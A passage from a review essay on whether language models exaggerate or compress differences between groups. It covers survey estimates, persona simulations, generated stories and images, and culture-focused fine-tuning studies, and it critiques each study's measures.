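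GPT-4's estimates were on average about 1.5 points too low for Democrats and 0.5 points too high for Republicans, while the real gap averaged 1.1 points. Its estimated gap was therefore about 2.8 times the real one. The formula gives the same result, but only because two errors happen to cancel. It gives too much weight to small gaps and doesn't account for GPT-4's larger error about Democrats.

Some of this may not be exaggeration. A party's platform can be further from the centre than its average supporter, a problem that also affected the evidence on people. The survey data also cover several decades, during which the parties moved apart, but the prompts include no year. A model that described today's parties correctly would therefore appear to exaggerate. People made their estimates during those decades, so this could also explain part of the difference between their estimates and the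 models'.

### Warnings, reasons and revisions

People can sometimes correct for a mental shortcut once they notice it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried similar remedies in the prompt. One prompt began with a warning that described the representativeness heuristic. Another asked the model to give reasons for its answer. A third showed the model its first answer with the warning and asked for a revision.

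To score the results, Jeoung and colleagues found the answer that most strongly distinguished a party in the model's output, then divided its likelihood ratio by the share of the party's members who actually gave that answer. On the political issues, this index fell for GPT-4 from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 after revision. For GPT-3.5, it fell from 69 to 22, 19 and 41 respectively. It stayed at about 10 or 11 for Qwen2.5-72B, and rose from 11 to 17 with the warning for Llama 3 8B. They say the unmodified prompt consistently gave the highest index, but their own figures for Qwen and Llama contradict this.

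A lower index doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. On the scale from liberal to conservative, Llama 2 70B answered 5 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats all 20 times. Those answers are close to the real averages of 5.1 and 3.5, yet the index is 84 because the model never gave both parties the same answer. Real party members' answers overlap, so their index is only 16. A prompt could therefore lower the index just by making a model's repeated answers more varied. Jeoung and colleagues do not report γ for the modified prompts, so it is unclear whether the remedies brought the estimates closer to the truth.

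All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repetition of this test on models from 2026.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues found compression in newer models' estimates. Their benchmark is a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations, and the ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society five times.

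Chance differences between small samples make the survey's spread across societies slightly too wide. Correcting for this raises the ratio of the estimated spread to the real spread from 0.43–0.49 to 0.47–0.54.

The models also had trouble telling which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averages across societies, averaged over all scenarios, was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. It varied widely by behaviour. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking.

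The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The more often people chose "vulgar", the better the models tended to identify the pattern across societies, even after Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how much societies differed. Choosing inconsiderate or senseless as the main problem did not predict better estimates in the same way.

Eriksson and colleagues first noticed the compression and the link with vulgarity in GPT-5's estimates. Before collecting data from the other three models, they preregistered both patterns as predictions, filing them publicly with rules for judging success. Both predictions held in all three models, so it is unlikely that the researchers picked out a chance pattern after the fact.

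The study departed from its registered plan in one way: Gemini 3.1 Pro produced hidden reasoning, which the plan had ruled out. The researchers also corrected the GPT-5 data, because their software had mistakenly read only about a sixth of the ratings. The correction lowered GPT-5's spread from 58% to 49% of the real spread, but the preregistered tests did not use those data.

Several further checks left the main result in place:

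- **Local languages.** For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers prompted the models in the language of the local survey. This removed between 22% and 69% of the missing spread and raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. In a closer test with four societies, the added variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.
- **Other questions and scales.** They asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100. Across the original and modified prompts, the spread stayed between 39% and 55% of the real one.
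- **Students.** About 70% of the people surveyed were students, so the researchers asked GPT-5 about students in particular. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

The models understated how much societies disagree about the behaviours, but exaggerated how much more acceptable some behaviours are than others. Within a single society, their estimates varied 1.33 to 1.58 times as much from scenario to scenario as the survey averages did. The compression between societies therefore does not reflect a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers.

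### Both studies on one scale

In this table, a value of 1 means the estimated difference is the same size as the real one. For the parties, the last column is the total estimated gap divided by the total real gap. For the societies, it is the spread of the estimates divided by the spread in the survey.

| Estimates by | Groups compared | 1 + 2γ | From the averages themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | US parties | 1.9 | 1.4 |
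| GPT-3.5 | US parties | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 | US parties | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | US parties | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | US parties | 2.5 | – |
| GPT-5 | 90 societies | – | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90 societies | – | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 societies | – | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 societies | – | 0.47 |

The figures for societies make the models look better than they are, because they count spread in the estimates even when it doesn't match the real differences between societies. A stricter measure is how much the estimates change with the real ratings, which Eriksson and colleagues report for the 16 societies in the language test. With English prompts, when a society's real rating was one point above the average, the models' estimates were only 0.28 to 0.45 points above their own average.

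When a model rates a society one point above the average, the real rating is likely to be only about 0.5 to 0.7 points above it. This rough estimate comes from dividing each model's average correlation by its spread ratio. Although the models' ratings vary less between societies than the real ratings do, the differences they show tend to be too large. To minimise squared error, a forecaster with equally poor information would compress the ratings even more, to about 23% to 33% of the real spread.

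Compression therefore doesn't rule out the kind of exaggeration that Bordalo and colleagues describe, which starts from the true distribution. If a language model has picked up only a fifth of a real difference and doubles it, its estimate is still only two-fifths of the real difference. But ordinary errors would also make the stated differences too large, so the norms data can't show that such doubling happens.

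### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Older models compress differences too, which counts against the models' age as an explanation. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), models predicted people's life satisfaction from details such as country, income and health. With personal circumstances accounted for, the real effect of living in a particular country ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, while the predicted effect was typically between −0.5 and +0.5.

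The number of groups could matter more. A question about Republicans brings Democrats to mind as the natural comparison, and vice versa, whereas a prompt about how people in Ghana rate singing on a bus suggests no particular rival. But the formal model compares a group without an obvious rival with everyone else, so estimates should still be exaggerated. Even if a lack of contrast could explain accurate estimates, only missing information would explain compressed ones.

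The benchmarks differ as well. Jeoung and colleagues compared estimates for parties with the averages of party members, while Eriksson and colleagues asked for the average rating and compared it with the actual average. Comparing parties with their members inflates the apparent exaggeration of party differences by an unknown amount, but it can't explain why the estimates for societies were too similar.

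The remaining possible explanation is the subject matter. People write far more about what divides Republicans from Democrats than about whether Chileans and Latvians disagree over reading a newspaper in a park. Models might exaggerate the differences that people discuss and miss the others, which would be a form of reporting bias.

### Testing the explanation

The results for kissing and flirting fit part of this explanation. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more openly, but they call this provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. Nobody counted how often texts mention each behaviour. The link with vulgarity also concerns how well the models identified the pattern of differences, not the size of those differences. It is therefore evidence that discussion helps a model learn, for example, who disapproves of public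 kissing, but not that discussion makes the model exaggerate.

Differences in widely discussed values are an intermediate case. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate answers to the World Values Survey in 40 countries. They combined the answers into two scales, one about tradition and religion and the other about matters such as tolerance and gender equality. Three of the eight spread ratios were reliably below 1 (0.65, 0.77 and 0.88), and the other five did not differ clearly from 1.

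Public discussion therefore seems to have made these estimates more accurate without making them overshoot. The models may also have learned this survey's results fairly directly, since researchers have published and discussed them for decades. Combining several questions into one scale may also have helped, because it cancels out some of the errors on each.

The same models did worse when Daryani and colleagues asked about change over time. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the typical movement. Since the questions and the countries were the same, accuracy must depend on whether the training text describes the particular difference, as well as on how well known the topic is. Writers probably compare countries more often than they describe how far one country has moved between two surveys.

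GPT-3.5 exaggerated the contrast between a liberal and a conservative party by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for all ten issues together. If more discussion led to more exaggeration, the party contrast should have been exaggerated the most, so these data do not fit that rule either. However, the real gap on the party question is unusually large, which leaves less room on the scale for exaggeration.

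Language models also seem to exaggerate political differences when they simulate survey respondents, though role-play can distort answers in other ways. Chen and colleagues report that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. They found a similar distortion for confidence in banks. Models may assume that politics divides people on everything, as people seemed to assume in the earlier surveys. They probably don't exaggerate most other differences. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), the median difference between groups of simulated respondents was about a fifth of the real one.

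### Directions without distances

A more precise explanation is that text teaches models which way groups differ but seldom by how much. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested this on eight political parties in Japan and South Korea. The benchmark was the share of each party's election manifesto that dealt with a given issue.

Seven models correctly identified which of four parties stressed an issue most in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. But when they had to rate a single party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always choosing the lowest level. They chose the correct level in 96% of cases when the prompt supplied the answers, so they were able to use the scale.

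Attia and Chudziak argue that writers often say one party cares more about welfare than another but almost never say how much more. A model trained on such text has little basis for estimating the size of the difference. It might place two famous opponents near opposite ends of a scale, and place a society near the world average when its training text contains little about how that society differs. The same lack of information about size could therefore lead to exaggerated differences in one study and compressed differences in the other.

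This account is plausible, but their experiment supports only the first half of it. The models mainly overrated how much parties stressed nearly every issue, which is little evidence of how far apart they placed the parties. The experiment also measured how much parties wrote about an issue, not which side they took. And models don't always push parties apart. Attia and Chudziak cite work by Caliskan and colleagues (2025) in which models estimated less extreme positions than human coders had recorded.

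A direct test would have the same models estimate both the average positions of Republican and Democratic voters in a stated year and the average ratings of everyday behaviour in pairs of societies. Researchers could also count how often texts describe each difference, instead of inferring the frequency from vulgarity or fame.

### Finished models and unknown training data

None of these studies varies the training data, so none can show whether training on a culture's most distinctive traits makes models exaggerate them. They test finished commercial and open models, whose training data mixes many sources in proportions that outsiders mostly don't know.

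Jeoung and colleagues come closest to isolating a stage of training, by comparing the assistant Llama 2 70B with its base version. On the ten political issues, the base version's estimated gaps add up to about 1.5 times the real total, and the assistant's to 2.0 times. This suggests that some of the exaggeration arose after the model learned from ordinary text, but this is a single comparison using one old model, and the two versions differ in more than their training data.

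Changing the prompt can have an effect at least as large. When Eriksson and colleagues used local languages for 16 societies, the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates rose from 41% to 82% of the real spread, even though the model was the same. To show that the choice of training data caused such a shift, researchers would have to train copies of one model on differently selected texts and ask every copy the same questions in the same language.

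## Language models asked to write, associate and role-play

To answer a survey question, a model estimates how common a given trait is. When it writes a story or answers as a member of a group, it also has to choose which traits to mention. Those choices can exaggerate a difference between groups even when the model's numerical estimates understate it.

Suppose a model estimates that the emblematic dish makes up 4% of breakfasts in G and 2% elsewhere, so the difference is a quarter of its real size. Suppose also that its stories mention every breakfast of that dish but only one in ten of the others, because the others add little to a plot. The dish then makes up 29% of the breakfasts mentioned in stories about G and 17% in stories set elsewhere. This difference of about 12 points is one and a half times the real one.

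Human writers also prefer noteworthy details, so the most useful studies of free writing compare a model's text with what people write or do. Most studies of free writing lack such a comparison.

### Persona against topic

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published the first formal test for caricature in simulated people. They tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It wrote online comments as 15 kinds of people on 30 subjects. Each subject had a general version, such as cars, and a specific one, such as overcoming a fear of driving. GPT-4 also answered 30 opinion-poll questions as if in an interview. The researchers collected 100 texts for every combination.

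In the first of the test's two steps, a classifier tries to distinguish, for example, a nonbinary person's comments about computers from those of an unspecified "person". If it fails, the comments don't set the persona apart and can't be a caricature.

If the first step succeeds, the second measures exaggeration on a scale from topic to persona. GPT-4 writes as a nonbinary person with no set topic, and the researchers find the words that distinguish this text from the unspecified person's comments about computers. They use these words to score each new comment. A comment scores 0 if it is as close to the topic as the unspecified person's comments, and 1 if it is as close to the persona as the text with no set topic.

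The classifier recognised every persona in the interviews more than 95% of the time, so the first step could not separate good simulations from bad ones. In the second step, caricature scores for the online comments were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. General, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and education produced more caricature than specific ones, and more specific versions of the health topic scored lower. This is probably because a vague topic gives the model little to write about except the persona.

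A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, because the scale can miss a stereotype that fits the topic. With no topic set, GPT-4 writing as a woman praised a new vacuum cleaner, and its comments as a woman contained other gender stereotypes.

The classifier's accuracy also depends on how much text it receives. Given one breakfast from a perfectly calibrated model, no classifier could tell G from elsewhere more than 54% of the time. Given 50 breakfasts from one place, a classifier could be right about 90% of the time just by checking whether the emblematic dish appears at least three times. High accuracy therefore shows that groups are recognisable, but it is evidence of exaggeration only when it exceeds the accuracy for comparable human text.

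### Answers that resemble outsiders' imitations

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions while playing members of 16 groups.

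One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Six measures of similarity for each of the four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were reliably closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the pattern held for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision but was much weaker for White people. The pattern disappeared when the models were asked to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively.

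When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. People with impaired vision presumably have opinions about immigration that are unrelated to their eyesight, so the answer shows how a distinctive trait can displace everything else about a person.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people seldom state their identity when they write, so a label such as "Asian person" appears mostly in text about the group, much of it written by outsiders. In support of this, using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt instead of "Black man" often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, though names had less effect for White personas.

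The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The two GPT models typically covered only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, didn't solve this. Even at the highest setting tried, where GPT-4 wrote nonsense, its answers varied less in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the cross-entropy loss, which they say rewards likely answers. But that loss pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training text, so the further training that turned all four models into assistants is at least as plausible a cause.

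### Inkblots and abstract paintings

Models could learn many group differences from published surveys and commentary. To avoid this, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) used 12 images with no agreed meaning (four inkblots and eight abstract artworks) in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

In the first-order task, 300 people looked at four of the images and gave three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each brought to mind. In the second-order task, other people predicted what members of two contrasting groups, such as city people and country people, would say. There were five such pairs, with 300 participants for each. GPT-4o mini and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, both from 2024, did the same tasks. For the first-order task, the prompt told the models which group they belonged to.

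The two models then had to guess which of the two groups the seven answers came from, using only the answers themselves. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini guessed correctly, where 50% is chance.

| Answers by | Task | Political party | Gender | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | First-order | 49.3% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
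| People | Second-order | 65.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | First-order | 50.5% | 50.9% | 77.3% | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Second-order | 90.4% | 84.9% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama | First-order | 64.0% | 59.9% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama | Second-order | 79.3% | 90.4% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 85.7% |

Groups of real people were almost impossible to tell apart by their own answers. People still expected the groups to differ, and the models predicted much sharper differences than people did. When GPT-4o mini answered as a member of each group, its answers also barely distinguished the groups in three of the five pairs. Personality was the clearest exception for both models.

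Zhao and colleagues call the models' predictions "stereotype hallucination" because they bore little relation to how the groups actually answered. These invented differences aren't caricature, which by definition requires some truth to the subject. But they show that a model can describe two groups as near opposites even when the groups hardly differ.

The second-order prompt encouraged this by falsely stating that research had found significant differences between the groups, and by asking about both groups together, which invites contrast. People and models received the same prompt, so comparing them is fair, but the rise from the first-order to the second-order task partly reflects the change of prompt.

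The classifiers had no examples of real answers to learn from, so they could recognise only differences that matched their own associations. They would sort conventional stereotypes easily, but if introverts really did see inkblots differently in some unexpected way, the classifiers could easily have missed it. Self-recognition is a smaller problem, because GPT-4o mini sorted both its own answers and Llama's better than Llama did.

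Like Chen and colleagues' figures for explained variation, the 99.9% figure could reflect exaggeration, homogenisation or both. The models' answers varied less than people's, which alone makes two groups easier to tell apart.

In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-4o mini received a participant's answers to three images in the prompt and had to predict the answers to a fourth. Its predictions for different people were too similar, but they correctly showed little difference between groups, so they are evidence of homogenisation rather than persistent stereotypes. The abstract describes this experiment as fine-tuning on real participants' answers and says that stereotype hallucination continued afterwards, but the model received no training.

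### National emblems in stories

A model has more freedom when it writes a story than when it lists seven answers. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories are full of mountains and fjords, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". Nearly every Palestinian story has an olive tree.

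The generated stories differ in their national emblems, but most countries get the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town or village and solves a minor problem by reviving traditions and organising a community event. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot, in which the hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom.

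Some of the emblems are also wrong. Heroines in the Norwegian stories are often called Freya, a very rare name in Norway today, and the stories put deep pine forests beside fjords, where they seldom grow. These details make a story seem Norwegian to outsiders, but they don't exaggerate anything typical of Norway.

The prompt asked for a "potential Norwegian story", though, and a person given that instruction might also include a fjord. Without human stories written to the same prompt, we can't tell from the fjords how much the model exaggerates. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the repetition, since 20 out of 50 Norwegian authors would be unlikely to choose the same title.

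*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a story depends on such markers. Five models wrote stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. A classifier trained on GPT-4o mini's stories scored 0.968 out of 1 at identifying the nationality. When the researchers hid the 11% of words most closely tied to each nationality, the score fell to chance. For the other four models' stories, they had to hide between 9% and 17% of the words.

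Many of these words are appropriate. The boy in the story is Timmy in America, Liwei in China and Arjun in India, and he plays baseball, cricket or hockey depending on the country. Fewer than 2% of the marker words in GPT-4o mini's stories were on a list of known stereotypes, even for Australia, which had the highest share. The list has gaps, because its compilers started with suggestions from language models and then asked residents of each country to check them. Still, the study shows that stories can be almost perfectly recognisable while containing few listed stereotypes.

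With the marker words hidden, stories for different nationalities shared between 26% and 67% more four-word sequences, depending on the model. Bhatt and colleagues take this as evidence of a common template. But the overlap remained small, rising from 1.6% to 2.1% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers also didn't retrain the classifier on the stories with hidden words, so it may have missed subtler differences that it hadn't needed to learn.

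### Filter coffee every morning

Readers who know a place can judge details that can't be assessed by counting words. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 places in India marked errors in 540 stories set where they lived. The stories came from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story. These figures include spelling mistakes, wrong geography and faulty logic, so they are not rates of caricature.

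Of the seven types of error, clichés come closest to caricature. Bhagat and colleagues define them as stereotypes, exaggerations and romanticised tropes, and note that they can be accurate. In an earlier round of interviews and surveys, a participant objected to a story's claim that filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian household: "Yes we drink coffee, but not always filter coffee." In another story, schoolchildren in Rajasthan wore clothes better suited to a festival. Participants complained that the stories relied on what outsiders know about a place.

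Counting cultural references would not have identified the worst stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories contained the most, about 87 each, compared with 46 for Llama 3.3. But Gemini's also had the smallest share of misrepresented references, 4.5%, and readers found them the easiest to relate to. Local readers can enjoy local detail when it is accurate and fits the story.

The researchers also turned errors from the model-written stories into quiz questions, and the models answered 77% of these correctly in English. Models can therefore make mistakes in their stories about facts they state correctly when asked, as in the breakfast example. However, the quiz tested facts rather than how common things are. A closer test would ask a model what share of South Indians drink filter coffee in the morning, then have it describe a few hundred ordinary mornings and compare its answer with the share of people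 drinking filter coffee in those descriptions.

### Image generators and hidden instructions

Many image generators include a language model that rewrites the user's request before the image is generated. Users of the web versions usually can't see the rewritten text or turn off the rewriting. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) obtained the rewritten text from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5. They requested 280 scenes, such as a living room, first without naming a country and then in 31 combinations of country and language.

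They identified each country's distinctive words with a measure similar to CANDLE's distinctiveness score. Any such measure will find distinctive words, so how widely the rewriting spreads them is more informative. For Switzerland, Finland and other strongly affected cases, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared even in scenes about politics or advertising, and the rewriting added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts for Egypt.

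Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changes the pictures by giving both the original and the rewritten requests to two open image generators that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten requests. India was a partial exception, because the generators added bindis and dhotis even with the original requests. The main experiment covered four English-speaking countries and rewriting by only one system, but the matched requests make it strong evidence that the rewriting caused the differences. Even an image generator trained on perfectly representative photographs would draw a kangaroo if its instructions mentioned one.

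Clothing is a rough measure of how far generated pictures depart from everyday life. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, had DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview draw people of 206 nationalities cooking, jogging, playing football, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. Traditional clothing appeared in 28% of the 2,060 pictures, and in 70% of those for the Middle East and North Africa. Many people in that region do wear such clothes to a café, and the study has no figures on how many. The jogging and football pictures are firmer evidence, because in 16% of them at least one person wore something unsuitable for the activity, although the unsuitable clothing also included suits.

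The share of images judged stereotypical varies widely between studies. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images of their own countries. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), raters called 10% to 16% of each model's images stereotypical. People can also recognise a stereotype without resenting it. Swiss participants in *Back to the Communities* said the images matched an idealised picture that Switzerland itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

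Automated judges avoid disagreements between raters but may share the generators' stereotypes. Alsudais had three widely used models, CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, score how well each picture matched its description. When the description named the country, pictures with traditional clothing scored higher. When it didn't, this advantage shrank or reversed. The models apparently used traditional dress as evidence that a picture showed the right country, which is another example of individuation. A developer who used such scores to choose training pictures would unintentionally select for distinctiveness.

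## Experiments that train or steer models towards a culture

Experiments that fine-tune a model on cultural data, or alter its internal state while it writes, come closer to answering the question than tests of finished models do. But none of them trains one copy of a model on a culture's distinctive traits and another on an ordinary sample of its traits, then checks the resulting differences between groups against a survey. CultureSPA comes closest to this design in how it chose the data, and an experiment with the PLURAL dataset comes closest in what it measured.

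### Keeping only the answers that change

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) wanted to adapt a model to many cultures without collecting data from any of them. Their method, CultureSPA, uses what the model already associates with each country. They had Llama 3 8B write 13,000 questions in the style of the World Values Survey and removed 153. The model then answered each remaining question once with no mention of culture and once as a person from each of 18 countries.

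Xu and colleagues put a model's answer into the training data only if naming the country had changed it from the model's default. Of the 231,246 answers (12,847 questions for each of 18 countries), they kept 62,127, or about 27%. The discarded answers all matched the default, so the average difference from the default is 3.7 times as large in the training data as in the full set.

Xu and colleagues assume that the answers that change when a country is named are "the most representative" of its culture, which is close to how Kahneman and Tversky used the word. But they compare those answers with the model's default answers, not with other people's. The defaults seem to have been close to the answers the model gives for an American, because naming the United States changed very few of them, while naming Asian and African countries changed the most. The kept answers also came from the model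 and not from people in those countries, so any stereotype the model already had went into the training data.

The gains were small. With a prompt that names the country, the average alignment score rose from 66.22 to 67.29 out of 100 after training. It rose for 14 countries and fell for China, Ethiopia, Germany and New Zealand. Without training, the model scored 67.50 when a longer prompt asked it to consider which cultures the named one resembles and which it differs from. Xu and colleagues then used this longer prompt to produce the training answers, and a third of the answers changed instead of 27%. The model trained on them scored 68.01 with the shorter prompt.

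They also compared their set of changed answers with two other training sets of the same size. One contained only unchanged answers, and the other was a random sample of all answers, of which about 27% would have been changed. Training on unchanged answers raised scores for a few countries, such as Canada and Britain, but lowered them for Asian and African countries. The random sample raised scores across cultures, and the changed answers raised them most.

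Xu and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a direct test of selection by distinctiveness, and selection did better on the experiment's own measure. This makes sense if the model understated cultural differences to begin with. Before training, it gave very similar answers for some countries that differ in the survey. As with MCLR, adding contrast can correct this, and whether the model then exaggerates the differences depends on how much contrast is added. Xu and colleagues' score can't show whether their training added too much.

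### Why the score misses exaggeration

The alignment score reduces each country's survey answers to the most common one and measures how far the model's answer is from it. Suppose a model has learned to give G's three breakfasts probabilities of 47%, 15% and 38%, the shares that come from weighting G's data by the likelihood ratio. If it answers with its most probable option, the everyday breakfast, it gets a perfect score, even though it gives the emblematic dish nearly four times its true share. A model that gives the everyday breakfast a probability of 100% also gets a perfect score.

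Xu and colleagues also calculated how similar the model's answers were for each pair of countries and correlated these similarities with those in the survey. In the survey, the 18 countries form two clusters, with North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand in one and the rest in the other. The trained model reproduced these clusters more faithfully. But a correlation ignores overall size, so it would be the same if training had made every difference between countries twice as large as it should be. Comparing the average similarity in the model's answers with the average in the survey would have revealed such an error.

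The test of data quality doesn't help either, because it varies which questions the model writes but not the rule for keeping answers. When one question per topic replaced the 260 survey questions that served as examples for writing new ones, the score stayed practically the same, at 67.28. Quadrupling the amount of data raised the score only to 67.53.

### Real respondents and uniform answers

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 24,000 questions answered by real people, 20 from each of 14 countries, chosen so that their answers varied. This procedure didn't favour traits that set a country apart. Agreement with real respondents rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but disagreement between personas from different cultures fell to less than a third of the human level. It fell similarly when American and Australian respondents were left out, so an excess of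 data from those countries can't explain the drop.

Models can therefore make cultures too alike after training on data that nobody selected for distinctiveness. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models settling on the majority's answer. Their measure of agreement favours that answer because it compares each simulated person with one real person. In culture G, a model that always names the everyday breakfast agrees with a random person 70% of the time. A model that names the three breakfasts in their true proportions represents the population more accurately but agrees only 54% of the time, as often as two random people from G do.

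Their figures support this explanation only in part. People gave the most common answer 50% of the time, the untrained models between 39% and 42%, and the trained models between 46% and 58%. But the trained models used fewer than two different answers per question on average, so their figure would be close to 100% if they hadn't often settled on a different answer from the most common one. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a cautious middle position that is close to most people's views. However, an option that more than half of people choose always has the smallest average distance from people's answers, so "trust somewhat" would have been the better compromise.

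The way they collected the answers may explain more. They used a temperature of 0, so a model always gave its most probable answer. In the training data, the answers to four-option questions were spread fairly evenly across the four positions (22%, 29%, 28% and 21%). Even a well-calibrated model that had learned such proportions for a single question would give the 29% answer every time, and the other 71% of opinion would disappear from the results.

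Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained models also answered at a temperature of 0 and had diversity scores between 17.5 and 31.2. Training must have made the answers depend less on the persona. But part of that change may accurately reflect how people answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, cite work by Hu and Collier in which details such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. A model that had learned this would give each answer nearly the same probability for many different personas, so at a temperature of 0 most of them would get the same answer. Comparing the models' probabilities with the survey would show how much of the variety is really gone.

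Zhang and colleagues also propose a cause inside the network. Training tends to find low-rank solutions, in which a model's internal states vary along only a few independent directions. They suggest that this leaves fine-tuning little room after the first round of training, so it stores the strongest patterns and drops the rarer ones. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons listed before training were still listed afterwards, and in most models the newly listed neurons numbered less than half of the original list.

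The trained models thus seem to rely on fewer and mostly different neurons. But a model that gives everyone the same answer would probably need fewer neurons anyway, so the use of fewer neurons could be a result of the uniform answers rather than their cause. Zhang and colleagues offer their account as an interpretation and say they haven't tested it causally.

### Preference training on representative samples

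In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used a measure that can detect exaggeration. They started from a values survey with nationally representative samples in 92 countries and picked 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the country's population by sex, age and education. They then had language models turn each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas with two replies, one that fits the person's values and one that contrasts with them. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

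Before training, they checked how this conversion affected the differences between countries. A simple classifier identified a person's country, out of five, 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance. The variety of people within each country also stayed close to the original.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which rates societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's real scores. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India).

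The average error doesn't show whether the trained copies overstate or understate the differences between countries, but the study also measured how far apart the five copies were. They showed only about 18% of the variation among the real countries, or 30% with ordinary fine-tuning instead of preference training. If training had turned the copies into caricatures, the figure should have been above 100%.

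Agarwal and colleagues say that current training methods erase much of each country's distinctiveness. The figures also allow a milder reading, that training created only part of that distinctiveness. All five copies started as the same model, so the 18% of the real variation that they show came from training. The two scales also may not match exactly, because the real scores come from questionnaires given to middle managers, while the copies' scores come from an automated judge reading replies to dilemmas.

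The difference between 18% and 30% fits the mathematics of preference training. Suppose respondents choose between replies A and B, and the model starts with no preference. With enough training, the best solution is

odds of A in the model = (odds of A among respondents)^(1/β)

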